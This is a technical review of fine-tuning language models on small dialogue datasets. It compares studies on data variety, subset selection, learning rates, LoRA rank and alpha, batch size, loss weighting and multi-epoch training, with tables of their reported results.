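Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, found a case where variety hurt. They generated questions and answers about long passages, then replaced some of the questions with paraphrases of others, keeping the total fixed. GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, did worse as the share of paraphrases fell. Over the same range, Llama 3.2 1B improved at first and then got worse. On short stories, where they varied the number of seed topics, more variety helped both models.

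They attribute GPT-2's results to "fitting difficulty". Paraphrases of one question require much the same change to the weights, so each reinforces what the model learned from the last. Different questions require different changes, but all the datasets got the same three epochs and the same small adapter. Training may therefore end before a weak model has learned even its training examples, which is underfitting. If so, the remedy is more training or a larger model, and reducing the variety would only hide the problem.

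The study doesn't confirm this explanation, because it reports loss only on test data. An underfitted model would also have a high loss on its training questions. If the training loss were low, the more likely cause would be that the generated questions differed from the real test questions. The 1-billion-parameter model may be an example of this, since larger generated datasets made it worse too.

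### Limits of generated conversations

A model can generate thousands of conversations cheaply, but their variety is limited by the material they are generated from. The 760 counselling sessions built from 76 diagrams are one example. *Evolution without Large Models* (2025) tested a similar limit directly. GPT-3.5 condensed a small set of examples into general principles for doing a task well, and a 7-billion-parameter model used these to write single-turn training data for models of about 2 billion parameters. With the number of principles fixed, results improved as the dataset grew from 5,000 to 20,000 examples and then stopped improving. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the principles. But overfitting would normally make results worse, and a plateau would also be expected if the later examples contained nothing new.

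Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, studied generated conversations of one to three turns. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote them, starting from randomly chosen descriptions of people, and another model chose the better of two final replies. The researchers fine-tuned three base models on the chosen replies and then trained them further on the preferences, so the results don't show the effect of supervised fine-tuning alone. $100 bought roughly 9,800 conversations and $1,000 roughly 98,000. Most of the gain in helpfulness came within the first few hundred dollars. At $1,000, two models had levelled off and the third, Olmo 3 7B, had got worse. A judge preferred Olmo's replies to the reference replies 79.4% of the time, down from 87.6%, and the share of Olmo's replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

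Banerjee and colleagues think that conversations from a single generator gradually stop adding anything new, and random personas evidently didn't prevent this. They tested generated data against HelpSteer3, in which people followed written guidelines to compare assistant replies. They estimate that such data costs $1.30 per example. Two of the three models did better with 10,000 of these examples than with any amount of generated data. The human-labelled data was therefore more useful per example, although generated data gave better results at every budget up to $1,000.

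Human labelling didn't guarantee quality either. Models trained on Reddit comments, with users' votes as the preferences, did worse than the untuned models. Mixing generated and human-labelled data also didn't beat using the better of the two alone. However, the mixes were set by share of budget, so even when 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human-labelled data, generated examples outnumbered human-labelled ones by about 1.3 to 1. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a few hundred carefully chosen human conversations would add to a generated set.

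### Choosing a subset

A developer with a large pool of conversations may prefer to train on the best few thousand. Many selection methods look for difficult examples, such as those whose replies the model predicts badly. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five such methods on three multiple-choice datasets and found that random choice often did as well or better. They argue that difficult examples come from too small a part of the pool. To measure this, they sorted the examples into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the pool, P(j), with its share of the subset, Q(j):

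JSD = ½ Σⱼ P(j) log[P(j)/M(j)] + ½ Σⱼ Q(j) log[Q(j)/M(j)]

M(j) is the average of the two shares. If half the pool is about family and half about work, a subset with the same balance scores 0, while one entirely about family scores 0.216 with natural logarithms. Accuracy fell as this divergence rose, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Subset size may explain some of this, because small subsets tend to match the pool less closely and give the model less to learn from.

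Choosing one example from each cluster did about as well as random choice on these datasets. The researchers also tried it on a pool of 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which mixes many kinds of task. With 2,500 examples, it did better than random choice on a broad knowledge test (62.6% against 61.2%), the same on reasoning and worse on programming (31.8% against 36.5%). With 12,500, it did better on programming too. A random sample of a few thousand is therefore hard to beat unless the pool is very uneven.

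Other comparisons also favour caution about elaborate selection methods. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that many of them do worse than random selection when picking large sets from large pools. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied methods that start from a few examples of the target task and found that none was best in every case. Methods that compare examples by their gradients often did best for small subsets, but their advantage shrank as the subsets grew.

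The closest evidence for multi-turn dialogue comes from Li, Zhang and Ye's *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026). Their method groups conversations by what the user asks for, then picks those in each group that stay on topic, add new information and answer in a suitable form. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a chat model, on different selections from Baize, a general dialogue collection, and GPT-4o scored the replies out of 10 on three multi-turn tests.

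| Training data | MT-Eval | ConsistentChat | TopDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 8.04 | 8.11 | 7.12 |
| 10,000 random dialogues | 8.00 | 8.46 | 6.58 |
| All 54,456 dialogues | 8.09 | 8.42 | 6.61 |
| 10,000 selected dialogues | 8.16 | 8.52 | 7.12 |

The selected dialogues did best, mostly by small margins. On TopDial, which tests task-oriented conversation, their only benefit was avoiding the damage that the other two datasets did. Even with the selected data, the tuned Qwen3 8B scored below the untuned model on this test (7.32 against 7.71). Random selection again did fairly well. With Qwen3 8B, it had a better average rank than three of the six rival selection methods.

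The researchers also tested parts of their method separately, using a different scoring prompt. On TopDial, random selection scored 6.20, grouping alone 6.30, quality scoring alone 6.46 and the full method 6.48. In this noisy collection, removing bad conversations seems to have mattered more than spreading the selection evenly.

### More conversations or more kinds of conversation

In the table above, training on all of Baize instead of a random 10,000 conversations added over four times as many again of the same general kind, but changed none of the three scores by more than 0.09. Extra data helped more in a narrow domain. When Li, Zhang and Ye used 66,948 banking conversations instead of 10,000 random ones, the score on new banking conversations rose from 6.42 to 6.58, and the replies matched more of the names and terms in the reference answers.

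Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVE*, compared variety and quantity more directly, though for multi-step tool use rather than conversation. They trained Qwen3 8B on tasks involving tools such as web search and medical databases. Widening the range of training tasks and tools improved performance on unfamiliar tasks more than adding examples did, even when the more varied set had a quarter as much data. With the same amount of data, training only on search and browsing worked well for similar tasks but helped little on others, and sometimes made performance on them worse.

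A developer who must choose between more kinds of conversation and more conversations of the same kind should therefore usually choose more kinds, as long as the replies stay good. More conversations of the same kind make sense when the model will be used only for that kind, or when the example replies are inconsistent and the model needs more of them to learn the pattern. This advice is extrapolated from single-turn examples, the only type used in LIMA's two comparisons, the work of Li, Li and colleagues and the experiment with fixed principles. None of the multi-turn dialogue studies here varied the number of situations while holding the total number of dialogues fixed.

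A developer can run that missing test on a small scale. From the 3,000 conversations about 1,000 situations, they would set aside 100 situations for testing. They would train one model on 900 conversations about 900 situations and another on 900 conversations about 300 situations, with the same number of updates. If the first model does better on the unseen situations, new situations are probably worth adding. If it doesn't, the more varied set may need longer training, so the developer should check how both models do on their own training conversations before concluding that variety doesn't help.

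## Learning rate, number of updates and adapter size

The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's weights. If the updates are too few or too small, the model can still behave much as it did before fine-tuning, even when the training dialogues are good.

### How far a short run can move the weights

The number of updates is

U = E × ⌈N / S⌉

The number of updates is E × ⌈N/S⌉, where N is the number of examples, S the batch size and E the number of epochs. N/S is rounded up because the last, smaller batch in each epoch also produces an update. With 3,000 examples, a batch size of 32 and one epoch give 94 updates, while a batch size of 8 and two epochs give 750. The second run goes through the data twice instead of once but makes about eight times as many updates.

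The real batch size may be larger than the one in the settings file, because training software often handles a few examples at a time on each processor and adds up the results before it changes the weights. With a batch setting of 2 and four such accumulation steps, the real batch size is 8 on one processor and 64 on eight. One epoch over the 3,000 examples then takes 375 updates on one processor and 47 on eight.

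The size of the updates matters as much as their number. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a close variant. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Adam moves a trained weight by roughly the learning rate at each update. The learning rate times the number of updates is therefore a rough upper limit on how far a weight can move.

| Updates | Learning rate | Farthest a weight could move |
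|---|---|---|
| 94 | 0.001 | 0.094 |
| 750 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
| 94 | 0.00001 | 0.00094 |
| 750 | 0.00001 | 0.0075 |

Actual movement is smaller than this limit because updates from different batches partly cancel. A schedule that lowers the learning rate linearly to zero halves the limit. In this table, eight times as many updates can't make up for a learning rate 100 times lower.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows that too few updates can reduce accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, on 100,000 maths examples at a learning rate of 0.00005. Results were about the same for batch sizes from 16 to 64, but accuracy fell from 72.71% to 65.28% at a batch size of 256, which they attribute to fewer updates. One pass over the data takes 1,563 updates at a batch size of 64 and 391 at 256. Even 391 is about four times as many as in the 94-update run.

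### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves them as they are and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. A layer normally multiplies its input by a matrix W. LoRA replaces W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns, where r is the rank. A reduces each input from n numbers to r numbers, and B expands these to m numbers, as many as in the layer's ordinary output. The software multiplies these m numbers by α/r and adds them to that output.

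A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. At rank 64 they have 524,288, or 3.1%. A higher rank gives the adapter more capacity, because it can respond to more separate features of the input. The factor α/r scales the adapter's effect. If α stays at 32, the factor falls from 4 at rank 8 to 0.5 at rank 64, so raising the rank also reduces the contribution of each part.

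Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product is zero, so the model at first replies exactly as the untuned model would. Thinking Machines points out that changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown, which makes the start of a run slow. It therefore suggests a higher learning rate for runs of under around 100 updates, about 15 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, compared with 10 times for longer runs. It describes the evidence for the higher figure as preliminary.

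The learning rate and α have partly overlapping effects. With the usual starting values, the size of the adapter's first changes depends on their product. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) argues that LoRA seems to need high learning rates only because people set α too low. With the learning rate held at a level typical of full fine-tuning, the best α was 256 or more in all four settings tested. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that the best learning rate falls as the rank r rises if the whole multiplier in front of BA stays constant instead of shrinking as r grows. A learning rate reported for a LoRA run is therefore hard to interpret without α and r.

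### A best rate near 0.001

O'Neill and colleagues used rank 64 and α = 32 in the main runs on their four customer tasks, and tried LoRA learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003 with batch sizes from 8 to 64. The best rate was about 0.001 for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, in both the Qwen3 and Llama families. Using 0.001 in every case raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with choosing the best rate for each.

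O'Neill and colleagues found that the best rate for full fine-tuning was about 0.00003, or 33 times lower than for LoRA. Thinking Machines had found a ratio of 9.8 in a sweep of 14 Llama and Qwen models. O'Neill and colleagues tried rates about a factor of three apart, so their ratio could be off by a similar factor. The two studies also used different schedules and run lengths. In both, the best rate for LoRA was about ten or more times higher than for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *lora primer* warns that people often keep their old rate by mistake when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA, which could easily leave a model underfitted.

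Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning did little harm by itself. In 72 matched comparisons, full fine-tuning always reached a validation loss at least as low as LoRA's, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the untuned model. LoRA trained between 3.1% and 12.6% as many parameters.

The learning rate can't be raised much above 0.001 without some runs failing. At 0.003, 38 runs failed to beat the untuned model's validation loss, 16 of them with Llama 3.1 8B. Every run at a lower rate beat it, even at 0.00003, which is less than a thirtieth of the best rate. Beating the untuned model is therefore poor evidence that a run has learned enough.

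O'Neill and colleagues also compared cosine decay of the learning rate with a constant rate when fine-tuning Qwen3 8B with LoRA.

| Learning rate | Constant schedule compared with cosine |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Better in all six cases, by 0.0175 nats on average |
| 0.0003 | About the same |
| 0.001 | Worse in all six cases, by 0.0448 nats on average |
| 0.003 | Worse by 2.03 nats on average |

A constant learning rate lets the weights change more than a decaying one does, but this helped only when the rate was too low. If a model improves when the decay is removed, the original learning rate was probably too low.

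### How much rank a small dataset needs

O'Neill and colleagues varied the rank on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, keeping α at 32 and the learning rate at 0.001.

| Rank | Validation loss compared with rank 64, in nats |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.006 to 0.010 higher |
| 16 | 0.003 to 0.006 higher |
| 32 | 0.001 to 0.003 higher |
| 128 | Between 0.0008 lower and 0.0004 higher |

They conclude that rank 8 is too small and that the benefit of a higher rank levels off at about 64. Halving or doubling α at rank 64 slightly increased the loss.

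These gaps are tiny, but in the earlier example of a 150-token reply, a gap of about 0.01 nats separated a model that usually made the wrong choice from one that never did. Using rank 8 could worsen a model's choices in a similar way, or not at all. O'Neill and colleagues didn't grade the output of these models or look for the best learning rate at each rank.

A lack of storage is unlikely to explain the gap. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. Its rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, so it could store about 6 million bits. The replies in the example dataset of 3,000 conversations take about 2.6 million bits, so even this adapter could in principle memorise them. However, the estimate is for a network trained for a very long time, and a small adapter may still learn more slowly than a large one.

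Baseten (2025) found a similar result with longer replies, in models fine-tuned to write clinical notes with about 1,000 output tokens per example. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning at every dataset size up to 30,000 examples. Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind only at 30,000.

Where an adapter is placed can matter more than its rank. Many early LoRA set-ups adapted only the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens. Thinking Machines got clearly better results from adapting the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-256 adapter on attention alone did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward layers, though each had about 250 million parameters. Attention-only adapters also did worse on a small dataset. A developer whose adapter covers only attention should extend it to the other layers before raising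 the rank.

### Conflicting advice on batch size

Thinking Machines recommends small batches for LoRA. In a test with 10,000 reasoning examples, both LoRA and full fine-tuning reached their lowest loss with smaller batches, and LoRA's loss rose more as the batch grew. Raising LoRA's rank didn't reduce this effect.

In *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Pareja, Nayak and colleagues recommend very large batches and low learning rates. They fine-tuned all the weights of base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, mostly on datasets of more than 200,000 examples. Granite 7B scored 6.41 on MT-Bench with a batch size of 128, 6.77 with 3,840 and 6.83 with 7,680. Of the learning rates tested, from 0.00002 to 0.0001, the lowest gave the best MT-Bench score.

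| | Thinking Machines | Pareja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | LoRA adapter or all weights | All weights |
| Examples | 10,000 in the batch test | Mostly over 200,000 |
| Measure | Loss | Scores on general tests |
| Batch size | Small | 3,840 or more |
| Learning rate | For LoRA, about 10 times the full fine-tuning rate | 0.00002 for Granite, 0.000001 for Mistral |

Differences in training method explain much of the disagreement about learning rate. A rate of 0.00002 for full fine-tuning is close to the 0.00003 that O'Neill and colleagues found, and Pareja and colleagues didn't test LoRA. However, their much lower rate for Mistral suggests that some models need separate tuning.

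Sources do disagree about batch size, but the advice to use large batches assumes far more data than a few thousand dialogues. Pareja and colleagues say they gave each batch size roughly the same number of updates, but the sample counts they report for the best MT-Bench scores work out to about 14,000 updates at a batch size of 128 and about 1,100 at each of the larger sizes. Either way, none of these runs was short of updates. With 3,000 examples, a batch of 3,840 would hold the whole dataset, so 1,100 updates would take 1,100 epochs.

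The studies also measure different outcomes. Pareja and colleagues found that models with a higher training loss did better on general tests, possibly because they stayed closer to the original model. This finding is useful for building a broadly capable assistant, but a developer who relies on it to teach a model a particular way of conversing could end up with a model that hasn't learned to converse that way.

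In their experiments, runs without warm-up, a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training, ended about as well as runs with 25 or 100 updates of it. This finding is more useful for small datasets, since 25 updates would take up more than a quarter of a 94-update run.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, dispute the rule that smaller batches are always better for LoRA. They trained for one epoch on maths data and tuned the learning rate for each batch size. An intermediate batch size worked best, and a poor choice could lower accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. With more data, larger batches still worked well, while rank and model size made little difference. Their smallest dataset had 25,000 examples, but the trend suggests a fairly small batch for a few thousand. This adds little training time, since O'Neill and colleagues found that epoch times at batch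 sizes of 8 and 64 were within about 10% of each other.

Trying a few learning rates is a better first response to suspected underfitting than switching to a modified version of LoRA. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 studies of such variants and found that 46 had used only one learning rate. When they tuned the rate separately for ordinary LoRA and nine variants, the best scores of all ten methods on maths with Qwen3 0.6B were within 0.84 percentage points of each other.

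### A rate of 0.00001 in DialogueForge

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DialogueForge*, used LoRA with a learning rate 100 times lower than the best one in the customer tasks. They fine-tuned three small models to play the human user in conversations with a chatbot. The data were 1,002 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and 413 from OpenAssistant, a volunteer-made collection. They tested each fine-tuned model on the collection it hadn't trained on. GPT-4o judged whether each generated conversation looked like a genuine exchange between a person and a chatbot, and the table shows the percentage that passed.

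| Model and training data | 6 turns, untuned | 6 turns, tuned | 12 turns, untuned | 12 turns, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Chatbot Arena | 35.1 | 55.9 | 4.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 72.6 | 78.0 | 26.9 | 60.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 27.4 | 40.2 | 10.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, OpenAssistant | 30.3 | 55.9 | 4.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAssistant | 64.6 | 72.6 | 32.4 | 53.3 |
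| Mistral 7B, OpenAssistant | 22.7 | 68.6 | 9.5 | 56.8 |

The settings look likely to cause underfitting. The batch size was 8 and training lasted three epochs. If each conversation was one example and training used one processor, the larger dataset gave 378 updates. With the learning rate falling steadily to zero, a weight could change by at most about 0.002 in total. In a run by O'Neill and colleagues with a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.001, the limit was about 0.3.

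Yet every model improved, one by 47 points. A model may need to change only slightly to write like a human user, because shorter and less orderly messages make a conversation look more genuine. A model can also beat the untuned one and still be underfitted, as happened in the runs at a learning rate of 0.00003.

The step size is also uncertain because the paper lists neither rank nor α. A high α would make the steps larger, but it would have to be 3,200 to match the first steps of a run with α = 32 and a learning rate of 0.001, which is far outside the usual range.

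Too little training also doesn't explain the differences in results between the datasets. Mistral improved far more after training on 413 conversations than on 1,002, even though the larger set should have given it more updates. The tests differed, but untuned Mistral scored similarly on both. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the Chatbot Arena conversations were of lower quality.

They didn't report the training loss or try other learning rates. Repeating the training on the same data at 0.0001 and 0.001 would largely show whether the original rate was too low. If the training loss fell and the conversations improved, the original models were underfitted, but if neither changed much, the low rate wasn't the problem.

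### Larger adapters in KnowSLM

In *KnowSLM*, Harbola and Purwar (2025) tried to get more from small datasets by enlarging the adapter. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, on generated questions and replies about subjects such as Delhi restaurants, a religious festival and an Indian space mission. With 500 to 2,000 records, the fine-tuned models did no better than the untuned one, even with the rank raised to 64 and α to 40. The models picked up the intended tone, including a poetic one, but failed to reproduce exact phrases.

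Too little adapter capacity is the easiest explanation for underfitting to reject. Harbola and Purwar saw little difference between ranks on datasets of under 100,000 tokens. Even at 2 bits per token, such a dataset contains at most 200,000 bits, while their rank-8 adapter had 104 million parameters. In the space mission experiment, an adapter of the same rank gave much better answers after training on 7,000 records than on 800. A rank-4 adapter trained on 7,556 restaurant dialogues learned some restaurant names too well and recommended those restaurants when they didn't fit the question.

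Raising rank and α also didn't increase the adapter's multiplier. These are the settings for the 520 records about the festival:

| Rank | α | α/r | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 1.50 | 104 million |
| 16 | 10 | 0.63 | 207 million |
| 32 | 18 | 0.56 | 414 million |
| 64 | 40 | 0.63 | 828 million |

The multiplier fell by more than half between rank 8 and rank 16 and then stayed about the same, so the experiment tested larger adapters but not larger steps.

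Too few updates remain a possible cause. With the same batch size and number of epochs, 7,000 records give almost nine times as many updates as 800. They also contain more facts and more ways of asking about them, so the improvement could come from the extra updates or the more varied data. Harbola and Purwar think more epochs might have helped the smaller dataset. They also say that duplicating records didn't solve the problem, which is some evidence against a simple shortage of updates. But they don't say how many copies they used, and they report no learning rate, batch size or number of epochs.

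The small datasets may also not have covered the facts that the test asked about. In a separate test with 30 questions on material the untuned model didn't know, a model that could consult a document answered more accurately than a fine-tuned one.

GPT-4o compared pairs of answers, and the instructions given in the paper put the untuned model's answer first. Harbola and Purwar acknowledge that such judges tend to prefer the first answer, but describe no test with the order reversed. Under the same instructions, the judge looks for specific knowledge, so a successful change of tone might not count in a model's favour. With only 30 questions, a model that wins 18 comparisons could also easily be no better than its rival.

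The results rule out capacity as the cause fairly well, but they don't show whether missing facts, too little training or a biased comparison is responsible. Measuring the loss on the 800 training records would show whether the model had learned them.

### Giving weight to the user's words

The choice of which tokens count also affects what each update teaches. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* tests a loss with adjustable weights:

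L = −[λₚ Σ log p(prompt tokens) + λᵣ Σ log p(reply tokens)] / T

Here λₚ and λᵣ are the weights of the prompt and the reply, and T is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. The usual loss has λₚ = 0 and λᵣ = 1. The researchers tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 on five base models. Their smallest dataset was LIMA's 1,000 single-turn examples. They trained on it for five epochs with a batch size of 64, or about 80 updates.

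| Model trained on LIMA's data | Average score, usual loss | Average score, best weights | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.57 | 24.68 | 0.45% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.15 | 38.97 | 2.15% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.44 | 41.07 | 1.56% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.31 | 52.99 | 1.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.48 | 50.54 | 11.13% |

On average, the best weights for this dataset were 0.35 for the prompt and 0.6 for the reply. But each gain is the improvement over the usual loss from the best of 35 combinations of weights, and that combination was chosen on the same tests used to measure the gain. Some combination would probably beat the usual loss by chance even if the weights made no difference, which could explain the gains of about 2% or less. The result for Llama 3 8B is harder to explain by chance, but it comes from only one model.

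The paper also cites earlier work in which counting every prompt token helped when there were few training examples or when long prompts came with short replies, and other work in which a small prompt weight helped with short replies. The paper's own data suggest a higher prompt weight when replies are long compared with prompts. That finding comes from comparing only three datasets, so it is weak evidence against the earlier results.

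In dialogue training, the context can outweigh the replies in the loss. In the support task of O'Neill and colleagues, the reply would make up only 3% of the tokens in the loss if every token counted equally, and would have only about 5% of the total weight with weights of 0.35 and 0.6. In either case, most of the training signal would teach the model to predict the customer's messages and background documents. A developer with long contexts and only a few hundred updates should therefore start with the usual loss, and add prompt weight only if it improves replies in new conversations.

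## Repeating a small dataset for several epochs

A developer with only 3,000 conversations can still train on them several times. Extra passes add updates, so they can fix underfitting that comes from too short a run. They also give the model more chances to learn the exact wording of each reply, which may cause overfitting. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reviews work on repetition in pre-training and gives about four epochs as the widely cited point after which repeats add little, though the developers of Phi-4 reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data. For fine-tuning, recent studies put the useful number anywhere from two to 64.

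Some of this spread arises because the studies use different baselines. A study that trains for eight epochs on 3,000 examples can measure the effect of longer training by comparing the result with one epoch on the same examples. To test whether repeats are as good as fresh data, it can instead use one epoch on 24,000 different examples as the baseline, which keeps the number of updates the same. Repeating the data may be much better than stopping after one epoch and still worse than using fresh data.

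### Thirty-two passes over 1,600 examples

Kopiczko and colleagues fixed the number of updates, so runs with fewer examples had more epochs. They fine-tuned three base models on long written-out reasoning that ended in an answer. The examples covered maths, programming, instruction following and general conversation. They kept only the first turn of each conversation and dropped anything over 10,000 tokens. With a batch size of one, each example gave one update per epoch. Every run in this table had 51,200 updates. The scores are average percentages of correct answers on two maths competitions and GPQA.

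| Epochs | Examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Token accuracy, Olmo 3 7B | Token accuracy, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 92.2 | 96.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
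| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Olmo scored 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, but 17% after one pass over 51,200. The learning rate, if anything, favoured the single pass, because the researchers had picked the rate that worked best for one epoch on the full set. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) also reports that a few epochs on less data usually gave better scores after fine-tuning than one epoch on more data with the same amount of computation.

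Token accuracy in the table is the percentage of tokens in a sample of training replies that matched the model's top prediction. It depended mainly on the number of epochs, and after 16 epochs it was close to 100% whether the dataset had 200 examples or 3,200. Scores stopped rising at about the time the model had memorised its training replies, so Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using token accuracy to decide when to stop training.

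The 4-billion-parameter model scored highest at 8 epochs, just before it reached full memorisation, and scored less than half as much at 128 epochs. Because the number of updates was fixed, the 128-epoch run had only 400 examples. The decline may therefore have come from too many passes or from too few examples, and this design can't separate the two.

### Learning to finish a long answer

Much of the improvement came from models finishing more of their answers. Kopiczko and colleagues counted how many of Olmo's attempts at GPQA questions ended before the length limit.

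| Epochs | Examples | Attempts that finished | Correct, out of all attempts | Correct, out of finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy tripled, but accuracy among finished attempts hardly changed, so on this test the extra passes seem mostly to have taught the model to finish long answers. The single-pass model may have finished mainly the easier questions, in which case repetition also improved the reasoning.

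Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo for 16 epochs on 400 solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and separately on 400 that ended in a right one. Training on the wrong solutions gave better results on GPQA (29.3% against 23.4%) and on one of the two maths competitions (40.0% against 37.3%), and slightly worse results on the other. They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may be useful practice. The result would also make sense if repetition mainly taught the form of a long solution.

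*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a similar pattern in maths and programming, with accuracy rising until the fifth or sixth epoch. The paper's suggested explanation is exposure bias. In training, the model continues from the true tokens, but in use it continues from its own, so a mistake can lead it into text unlike anything it trained on. A model with a 0.999 chance of avoiding a mistake at each token would finish a 150-token reply without one 86% of the time, but a 5,000-token solution less than 1% of the time. At 0.9999 per token, the figures are 99% and 61%. Many mistakes do no harm, but long solutions may benefit more than short replies from very thorough learning because they give the model more chances to make one.

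A chat model can already end a 150-token reply, so a developer who fine-tunes one on dialogue can't expect the gain that Kopiczko and colleagues got from their model finishing its answers.

### More examples for the same number of epochs

The result with a fixed number of updates doesn't justify discarding examples. In another experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo on maths solutions written by either a stronger model, Qwen3 8B, or a weaker one, Qwen3 0.6B. Rearranging their results by number of epochs shows how the average score changed with four times as much data.

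| Epochs | Examples | Score, solutions from 8B model | Score, solutions from 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 → 25,600 | 10.6 → 13.3 | 2.2 → 3.8 |
| 2 | 3,200 → 12,800 | 17.3 → 18.5 | 4.8 → 5.4 |
| 4 | 1,600 → 6,400 | 22.1 → 24.1 | 6.9 → 6.5 |
| 8 | 800 → 3,200 | 25.4 → 33.3 | 11.4 → 10.4 |
| 16 | 400 → 1,600 | 26.1 → 35.5 | 20.6 → 20.8 |
| 32 | 200 → 800 | 24.5 → 30.1 | 21.6 → 20.2 |

With solutions from the stronger model, more data raised the score at every number of epochs. Training on the larger dataset also took four times as many updates, so the new examples may not account for all of the improvement. With solutions from the weaker model, more data raised the score in three cases and lowered it in three.

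In the same results, training for more epochs raised the score even when the dataset didn't grow. With 3,200 solutions from the stronger model, the score was 17.3% after two epochs and 33.3% after eight. With 1,600, it was 22.1% after four epochs and 35.5% after sixteen. A base model learning to write long solutions was still badly underfitted after two epochs on about 3,000 examples.

### Validation loss and judged quality in customer tasks

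O'Neill and colleagues found a much lower best number of epochs when they judged by validation loss. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 examples from each of their four customer tasks, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and added Qwen3 1.7B. They did separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. In every case, validation loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose until the eighth, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. It rose faster for the 1.7B model than for the larger ones. Kopiczko and colleagues' smallest model also memorised its data soonest, so a small model may need fewer epochs.

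The judged score on the trained task didn't fall, even when the loss had risen by half or more. O'Neill and colleagues write in one place that the score "holds or rises" through eight epochs, and in their conclusion that it doesn't improve after about two. They recommend about two epochs because longer training weakened general instruction following.

They also compared repeated with fresh data, using LoRA, the two 8-billion-parameter models and three of the tasks. Replacing repeats of 5,000 examples with 10,000 different ones lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 lowered it in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average. Even with more data, four epochs gave a higher loss than the best shorter run in every case.

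Kopiczko and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues both saw validation loss rise with repetition, although their findings look opposed. Kopiczko and colleagues found repetition better only when they measured the share of correct answers, which O'Neill and colleagues didn't measure in that form.

The 30 comparisons are therefore weaker evidence about quality than their consistency suggests. If extra epochs can raise the loss without making the output worse, fresh examples can presumably lower it without making the output better. O'Neill and colleagues had the judge score these runs, but on only 50 examples each. A model with a true pass rate of 80% would typically score about six points too high or too low by chance on a test of that size.

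New conversations are better than repeating old ones when a developer can get them, because they can cover situations the dataset lacks. New replies to old prompts may also help. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compares two datasets with similar prompts, one with nearly twice as many replies per prompt. The model trained on the dataset with more replies did better throughout, though its accuracy still levelled off at the fifth or sixth epoch. A developer with no new situations to add could write a second good reply for some existing conversation histories.

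### How loss can rise while replies improve

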